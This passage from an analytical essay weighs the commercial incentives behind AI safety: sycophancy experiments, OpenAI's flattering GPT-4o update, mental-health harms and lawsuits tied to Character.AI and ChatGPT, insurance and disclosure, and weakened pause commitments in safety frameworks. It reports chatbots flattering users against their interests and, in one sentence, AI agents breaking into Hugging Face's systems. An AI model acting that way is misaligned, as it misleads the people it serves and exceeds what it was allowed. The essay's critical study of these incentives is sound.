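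The replacement won't show what buyers would pay to control their data either, because Anthropic doesn't charge for it. Customers pay only their cloud provider's storage fees, which Anthropic expects to be "immaterial". If sales to banks rise, other changes may be responsible. For example, the models that Anthropic released alongside the September announcement were less likely to divert harmless requests to more restricted answers. Anthropic said that interventions on medical and biological questions would fall by 85%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

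Anthropic could make a better estimate by comparing customers with zero data retention who received the temporary option with those who did not. If the first group's spending had risen by 40% by November and the second group's by 25%, this would suggest that the storage requirement had reduced the second group's spending by about 11% (to 1.25 times its starting level instead of 1.40). The groups would have to be alike in size and industry, which is doubtful, since Anthropic chose the eligible customers partly because storage was difficult for them.

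### The dispute with the Defense Department

The second dispute was about what a customer could do with the model. In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance of people in the United States or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

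In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, according to a draft of Anthropic's prospectus cited in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted under two supply-chain laws, according to a WIRED story that askhoma reposted as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

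Observer reports that OpenAI took over the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the two companies' limits may have differed less than the government's treatment of them suggests, though outsiders can't check how each company would have enforced its terms.

Daniela Amodei has been conciliatory in public. In June she described Anthropic's broader cooperation with the government as positive and said that every company would have its own red lines. But Anthropic also sued to reverse the designation, and the draft prospectus for its share sale warned that the February actions could cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions." When the public version appeared in late October, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) listed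 the Pentagon among the prospectus's notable risks.

### Comparing the loss with the gain

At its full value, the contract would have brought in $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of early 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic much more, because companies that sell to the military may avoid a supplier the military has called a risk. The blog anintent, citing Fortune, estimates that billions of dollars in revenue are at risk.

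The table compares the contract with two hypothetical larger losses. The last column divides nine months of each loss by $6.5 billion, the increase in Anthropic's subscription revenue in the first nine months of the year. The result is the share of that increase that Anthropic would have needed from people who approved of the refusal in order to make up the loss.

| Revenue lost in a year | Share of revenue at first-quarter pace | Share of revenue at third-quarter pace | Share of subscription growth needed to replace it |
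|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the whole contract) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| $1 billion | 5% | 1.5% | 12% |
| $3 billion | 16% | 4% | 35% |

A small public response, about 420,000 people paying $20 a month, would therefore have made up for the contract. A loss of $3 billion would be far harder to replace, and it would have looked especially serious in February, when Anthropic's revenue was less than a third of what it was by the summer. Managers who held firm then risked a much larger part of the company than later accounts suggest.

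Within days of the order, Claude reached first place among free apps in Apple's American App Store. This is the closest either case comes to consumers rewarding a company for protecting other people, though these consumers also stood to benefit, since anyone in the United States could be a target of domestic surveillance. But an app's rank depends on its current rate of downloads, and most people who download a free app never pay for it. Some were probably curious about a company they had just seen in the news.

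Business customers didn't leave Anthropic in large numbers over its trouble with the government either. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time on Ramp's data. Anthropic had been gaining on OpenAI since before the dispute, largely because of its coding tools, so this isn't clear evidence that customers rewarded the refusal. The data also reveals little about military contractors, who had the most reason to leave, because few of them are probably Ramp customers.

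The Defense Department went further than an ordinary dissatisfied customer can. A bank that disliked the storage rule could buy from OpenAI, but it couldn't order other companies' suppliers to stop using Claude or restrict Anthropic's exports. Reuters doesn't connect the June export restrictions with the February dispute, though the draft prospectus listed both among the government actions that could hurt the business. Part of Anthropic's loss was therefore a political penalty, and Anthropic would have lost less by refusing in a market where no single buyer had such power.

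Private customers may still have paid attention. The draft prospectus warned that the government's attitude could affect relations with commercial clients, and The Next Web reports that the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June alarmed clients who had built products on it. A company choosing a supplier for the next three years might prefer one on better terms with the government, whatever its own view of autonomous weapons.

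It is unclear from either dispute how much protecting third parties costs a developer, or how much the policies protected them. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic gives one example of what its new system is meant to catch, an operation in which attackers used several AI agents against roughly 50 organisations. The example makes the threat credible, but it doesn't show how many more attacks Anthropic would stop by storing data for 30 days than by using ordinary filters alone.

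With the Defense Department, the benefit to people outside the sale depended on OpenAI's terms. If those terms were looser than Anthropic's, the department could use OpenAI's model for what Anthropic had refused to allow. If they were as strict as Altman said, Anthropic's public stand may have helped to set them, and outsiders benefited from its refusal, though Anthropic alone lost the contract.

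## Unsafe features that sold, and what they later cost

In both disputes, customers resisted a rule that restricted them. Customers can also reward a developer for a property that harms them. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. It mostly harms the user who takes the bad advice, so it is a buyer-side safety problem, which markets should handle better than harm to strangers, but only if users recognise the harm.

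### Users prefer a chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the forum's readers had decided against the poster, the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time.

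Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticised it. The second experiment also varied whether the reply supposedly came from a human or an AI system. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the chatbot either supported them or disapproved. The table shows how many points an approving reply added to the average rating, on scales of about seven points:

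| Rating | Imagined conflict | Imagined conflict, human or AI reply | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
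| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the third experiment, approval made participants about 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

This is worse than Akerlof's used-car market, where buyers know that some cars are bad and lower their offers. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the worse adviser higher and often described it as "objective" or "fair". A warning label might not help much. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI system, but it influenced their judgement just as strongly.

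But the comparison was with a chatbot that disapproved, so participants may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral option. In this study, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose which to continue with. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

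Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but few users would connect it with their chatbot, so few would leave because of it.

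### Demand for flattery has a limit

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a more reassuring result. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions about topics such as investing, giving money away and forecasting share prices. Some participants first talked to an ordinary chatbot, which was already fairly sycophantic, and others to a version instructed to flatter more.

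Participants rated the more flattering version of the chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later decision, though this difference was only marginally significant. The ordinary chatbot improved participants' decisions. It made their answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer, and on average it moved people away from their initial leanings.

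These findings can be reconciled because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann compared strong flattery with the moderate flattery of current models, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality. Users may want a limited amount of flattery, and developers may already supply roughly that much. In that case, a developer would gain nothing by adding more and would lose some appeal by reducing it. Consistent with this, Conlon and Schwardmann found that all 54 other models they tested favored the user's initial leaning, and that this tendency had not increased significantly since 2024. If this explanation is right, competition keeps sycophancy at a harmful level but does not make it steadily worse.

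The subject of the conversation probably matters too, since someone who asks about an investment wants the right answer, while someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want support. No one in these experiments paid for a chatbot, so the experiments measure appeal rather than revenue.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI ran into the same preference among its own users in April 2025, while preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new training rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

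Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users in this test preferred the update's answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tested the update and said that it felt off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have resolved the disagreement, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

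OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and a week later said that releasing it had been the wrong decision. It also said that its expert testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company overrode a specific warning rather than a vague unease.

The update had done well in user tests, but after it reached all users on Friday, April 25, many quickly complained about the unearned praise. One got an encouraging answer about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". OpenAI decided on Sunday to withdraw the update and began doing so on Monday.

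But OpenAI went back only to a version from late March, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further because it would lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had put pressure on OpenAI to withdraw a chatbot that annoyed them, but not one that flattered them more subtly.

### Harm that business measures don't detect

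The Times found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI couldn't have known the scale of the problem at the time, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

After releasing GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. Losing all of them would hardly affect the company's figures, because ChatGPT reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026, growing by roughly a million a day, and would have replaced them in less than a day.

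OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't try to hold users' attention, but does track whether they return, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The experiments suggest that people also return for flattery, so a high return rate could reflect either. Return rates are also available within days, while evidence of harm may take months to appear.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had reduced the serious mental health risks.

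This evidence that safety can reduce demand is unusually direct, because it comes from a manager with access to the usage data. It doesn't show how much safety contributed, because competitors were also improving their models. The most attached users were a small group by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, with only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still choosing it every day (Fortune, 2026). In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. Better answers can apparently make up for a newer model's loss of warmth, at least for ordinary decisions.

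### The rise and bankruptcy of Character.AI

Companion chatbots sell a relationship, so a developer can't make that relationship less attractive to lonely or vulnerable users without weakening the product. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed real conversations, some very long. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message from either side expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway may be more likely to become romantic.

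Character.AI was one of the most successful companies in this market. Two former Google researchers founded it in 2021, and its app lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. The company reached a $1 billion valuation in 2023 after raising $150 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

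The penalties took longer:

- **2024:** Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had believed that he was in love with one of the app's chatbots. Her lawsuit alleged that the company neither offered help nor alerted his family when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In the same year, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders.
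- **2025:** Disney demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots that imitated its characters.
- **Early 2026:** Character.AI and Google settled several families' lawsuits. Kentucky sued in January, alleging that the chatbots had led children to harm themselves.
- **May 2026:** Pennsylvania sued because a chatbot had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist.
- **October 2026:** Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

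The company had also stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In early December 2026 it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid was about 3% of the company's earlier valuation. Disney had separately agreed to pay $20 million to license some of the company's technology. Accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer.

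### Whether the harm caused the failure

The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" for the bankruptcy, CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But court papers point to the cost of computing power and AI specialists, which had Character.AI losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. At that rate, the $150 million it had raised in 2023 would last about a year and a half.

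The losses were small, between 40 and 75 cents per user per month, based on reports of 12 million or more than 20 million users. A modest increase in subscriptions or advertising could have covered them. Excluding minors from the main product, a direct consequence of the harm, presumably made that increase harder to achieve.

Character.AI failed because nobody would keep covering its losses. Losses alone rarely destroy an AI company that investors still believe in. OpenAI lost far more in 2026 and could still raise money. Legal claims of unknown size are a good reason not to invest, but so is losing the founders to Google and later a chief executive and several technical staff to Disney. The harm probably contributed a good deal to the failure, but the company might have run out of money anyway.

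Courts, state governments and, most likely, investors put pressure on the company. Users apparently did not, since it still had millions of them when it filed for bankruptcy, two years after Garcia's lawsuit made the danger widely known.

Bankruptcy may also limit what the victims receive. Character.AI listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, and it hopes to settle all remaining legal claims together in bankruptcy court. This is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The families who settled earlier had an advantage because they had also sued Google, which can afford to pay.

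### Lawsuits against a company that keeps growing

OpenAI faces similar accusations. By November 2025 it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before his death. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. More than a dozen private lawsuits are also pending. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

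None of this has visibly slowed OpenAI's growth. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the company withdrew the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Its revenue was also growing quickly. Most people use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to these cases, so its growth is weak evidence that they are indifferent to safety. The growth does suggest that a large, varied business can survive harm that would ruin a small one.

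The same legal costs could put a start-up out of business but be a minor expense for its largest competitor. If a dozen lawsuits cost $50 million each, the total would be $600 million. OpenAI earned that much revenue in less than six days in the third quarter, but for Character.AI it would have been at least six times everything the company owned.

Reports of the Character.AI settlements give no amounts, so other developers can't use them to estimate what a similar case would cost. Some large settlements over other harms are public. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion in a copyright case. That is about eight days of its revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, but it was a much heavier burden at the time of the agreement. Facebook's owner, Meta, paid $650 million over facial recognition in Illinois and shut the feature down eight months after a court approved the settlement.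 Supporters of liability hope settlements will lead companies to remove features in this way, though the settlement may not have been Meta's only reason.

### Insurers mostly stay away

Insurance could make a developer pay for a distant risk now. If an unsafe design carries a 2% chance each year of a $1 billion judgment, full coverage should cost at least $20 million a year. A developer that cut the chance to 1% would save $10 million a year, starting with its next premium.

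Insurers can encourage care by requiring safety standards, inspecting their customers, charging safer ones less and refusing to pay after reckless behavior, according to the legal research group LawAI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites the precedent of fire insurers, who founded America's National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Local governments usually adopt such groups' model codes because insurers consider how strictly each community enforces them.

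But insurers have been withdrawing from AI, as the title of the CSIS article suggests. Semafor reports that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, arranged through the broker Aon, though sources dispute the figure. That was about three days of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies can't buy as much insurance as they would like, and that some have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic reportedly used some of its own funds for the copyright settlement, and it has warned investors that it may be unable to insure itself adequately.

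An insurer that excludes all AI risks doesn't reward safety, because it treats careful and careless developers alike. A developer that pays its own claims still has a reason to be careful, up to the limit of its assets. But it has no insurer to inspect its work, and an outside inspector might have noticed that nobody was testing for sycophancy.

More insurance would not necessarily help with the worst risks. In a separate post, LawAI argues that insurers are unlikely to be able to model many of the most significant AI risks or get developers to reduce them. Insurers use past claims to set prices. They may soon have enough lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers to do this, but they have no comparable record for catastrophes.

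### Share prices and AI incidents

Investors could also punish a company long before a court does, by selling its shares as soon as they learn of an accident. Few studies have examined how share prices react to AI incidents, and they provide little evidence about chatbot developers because OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic's are new to the market.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports the largest effect but has the smallest sample, five American companies. It found that incidents lowered their share prices by 21% on average, after allowing for movements in the wider market. If one of the five had lost all its value for other reasons and the rest had barely moved, the average fall would still have been about 20%.

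There is more evidence on computer security. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (Block, 2025) found that share prices fell on average when companies reported serious incidents between 2023 and 2025. But a stolen database directly harms the company and its customers, so investors may react less to an AI system that harms strangers.

*The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) studied expected harm rather than actual incidents, comparing companies with high and low environmental, social and governance ratings after ChatGPT's release in 2022. Within two weeks, the shares of low-rated companies had fallen 4 percentage points behind those of high-rated ones, even after allowing for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The gap was mainly tied to social ratings, particularly for data privacy and security. Option prices, which reflect what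 investors will pay for protection against a fall, also showed greater fear of losses.

This looks like a safety premium, paid as cheaper funding. But the finding covers companies in general, not AI developers specifically, and highly rated companies may differ from others in ways that happened to matter in those two weeks. It also fits the pattern that companies earn rewards more readily for protecting data than for protecting strangers.

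### Which harms companies report to investors

What companies tell their investors gives another view of which harms they expect to pay for. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk sections that the companies involved had filed before and after each one. They checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk at all, even in general terms:

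| Type of incident | Share never disclosed |
|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Fraud and scams | 42% |
| Privacy, discrimination, unsafe use and similar harms | 55–64% |
| Harm to society, such as disinformation | 98% |

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies disclose a harm in their filings once someone can make them pay for it. People can complain or sue when a company violates their privacy, but nobody in particular can sue over less reliable news. Fraud also fits this explanation, because scam victims bear most of the losses. Disclosure of many harms has improved since 2024, but companies still never mentioned 96% of harms to society.

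The study covers filings, not costs, so it can't show whether unreported harms cost the companies anything. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even system failures, perhaps because one incident hardly matters to companies of their size. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely omitted the risk that people rely on their chatbots too much or use them unsafely, the type of harm at issue in the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research by Jiang and colleagues, which found that share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk, so disclosure may soften the penalty.

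### Early gains and late penalties

Character.AI went bankrupt three years after it was valued at $1 billion. A delay like that makes a penalty less of a deterrent, because managers compare the later penalty with money they could earn now.

Suppose that an unsafe feature earns a company $60 million straight away. It also creates a 50% chance that the company will owe $200 million in damages three years later, an expected payment of $100 million. A company that can earn 10% a year on its money would need to set aside only $75 million today to cover that payment. A start-up whose investors expect 30% a year would value the same payment at $46 million:

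| Who decides | Penalty in today's money | Result of releasing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Established company, 10% a year | $75m | −$15m |
| Start-up, 30% a year | $46m | +$14m |
| Start-up that will have only $80m left | $18m | +$42m |
| Managers who will have left and keep their gains | $0 | +$60m |

The established company leaves the feature out, while the start-up releases it. If the damages doubled to $400 million, the first start-up would leave it out too, because the penalty would be worth $91 million today. The start-up with only $80 million left would still release it, since it could never pay the additional damages. Higher damages therefore deter mainly companies that expect to survive and can afford to pay.

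A penalty that arrives sooner deters more companies. If the damages were due after one year, the start-up with $80 million would value its expected payment at $31 million, up from $18 million, but that still wouldn't be enough to stop it. Stopping it would take a measure that applies before the feature earns any money, such as a required test for sycophancy or a rule against offering companion chatbots to children.

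## Release decisions and safety promises under pressure from rivals

Each of the leading developers publishes a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These rules apply before a model earns any money. They require little sacrifice while a company's models are far from dangerous. When a model comes close to a limit in its framework, the company has to give up time or revenue, or change the rule.

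### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development if the protections weren't ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A revision in October 2024 kept this commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped it. The new policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The gap is widest for AI that could do the work of a large team of top researchers. The policy recommends that all developers of such a model make a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't use or steal it to cause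 a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan promises ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and a public report for an outside expert to review, but it doesn't promise to stop if the argument fails.

The policy gives competition as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument about careful developers is common, but Anthropic is the company best known for disputing it. The policy also says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen",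 and it doesn't name any careless rival.

In place of the old promise, an appendix makes commitments that depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until it at least matches them |
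| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The first commitment follows the logic of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. The second resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that a firm will stop if it can see its rival stop. No commitment to delay covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is when a developer would lose the most by keeping such a promise. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

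The old promise also had exceptions, which became broader over time. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. By 2026, the policy no longer required a rival to have acted first.

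Some outsiders had taken the promise at face value. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly called the policy an explicit commitment and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He would still rather the company broke its commitments openly than silently. A promise can bring a company trust and recruits for years before it restricts what the company does, and Anthropic didn't have to give up those benefits when it withdrew the promise.

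### Exceptions for rivals in other frameworks

OpenAI added a narrower exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its decision to follow its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

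The requirement to announce a change is valuable because outsiders would at least know about it. The test of overall risk is less demanding than it sounds, because a second dangerous system on sale adds less danger than the first did. The first careless release therefore makes the test easier to pass. If several developers had the same exception, one reckless company could lower the standard at all of them to just above its own.

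### Shorter tests and late safety reports

Developers can also keep a framework unchanged but spend less time on the tests it requires. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety testing into one week to meet a launch date in May. The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to test o3, an upcoming model. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that some of that model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

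Safety reports also came late in 2025. The following dates come from the developers' own announcements and documents:

| Model | Release | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days |

Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a separate report because it wasn't a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor, but outsiders can't check the tests until they can read the report, and millions of people can use a model in three weeks.

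Anthropic faced the same competitors in those months and published its report on Claude Opus 4 on the day of release, May 22, so competition alone can't explain why the others were late. Anthropic made a different concession. Its list of past changes shows that on May 14, eight days before the release, it narrowed a security standard that Opus 4 was the first model to need, so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal the model. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly but at a convenient time, that so few employees could do this that they didn't significantly affect the risk, and that at this level of capability the main dangers didn't come from theft.

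### Holding back Claude Mythos

The clearest case of restraint came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public because it was too good at hacking. Only about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access, to find and fix flaws in important software, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Dario Amodei later said that Anthropic had had models of this class since February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote, as Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility*.

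In the month that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it had a model that it would later hold back without waiting for rivals to do the same. It had a lead at the time, and a company that believes it is ahead has less to lose by waiting. Its behavior fits the first row of the new commitments better than it fits a company that never makes sacrifices or one that makes them regardless of what its rivals do.

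Nobody has published how much revenue the delay cost. The estimates above put the margin lost to a month's delay at $0.2 billion to $1.05 billion. If ordinary preparation would have taken one of the four months anyway, the other three would have cost roughly $0.6 billion to $3.2 billion. The true figure may be near the bottom of that range, because Anthropic was growing quickly without Mythos. Its annualised revenue rose from $19 billion at the end of February to $30 billion in early April, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #163*.

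Big Technology asks whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for a shortage of computing power. If there was a shortage, restricting the model was a smaller sacrifice, because the company couldn't have served everyone anyway. The danger could be real under either explanation. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic had publicly demonstrated many bugs and won the cooperation of the largest technology companies, and that a false claim would have backfired quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

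The restraint probably brought Anthropic some commercial benefit. It gave the company closer ties with some of the world's largest software buyers. Reports that the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve had warned banks about the model also publicized its capability, since a model that dangerous is evidently powerful too. These gains came from protecting potential customers and depended on Mythos being impressive, so a developer that held back an average model would get no such attention.

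The limited release benefited everyone else by giving the partners time to repair software before the public could use a model of this class. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the capability, and the partners had up to half of that period to make repairs. OpenAI also said that it would release a separate cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. This is some evidence of a race to the top, though a limited release had also become a way to advertise a model's power.

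### The September call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models of the time. Now, he wrote, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

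1. Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow anything by itself, but the other steps depend on it, because evaluators inside each company could show rivals whether that company was really holding back.

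Slowing down was already a popular idea among the people building AI. Anthropic had called for a slowdown in June, Altman had said in July that developers might need to slow down, and more than 1,000 employees of leading companies had signed a petition for a deliberate pace, ETV Bharat reports. Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the "details need working through", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. His own proposal was a standards body that would test the most advanced models before release and could coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports.

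Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release is weak evidence for or against the critics' charge of hypocrisy, because Anthropic must have trained the model before the essay appeared, and Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The release does show that his call had no immediate effect on what Anthropic sold. Altman gave up something more tangible. He said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because, with everything happening in safety, it was an "ill-advised moment", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. OpenAI could still raise money privately, so the delay may have cost it little.

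### The antitrust suit

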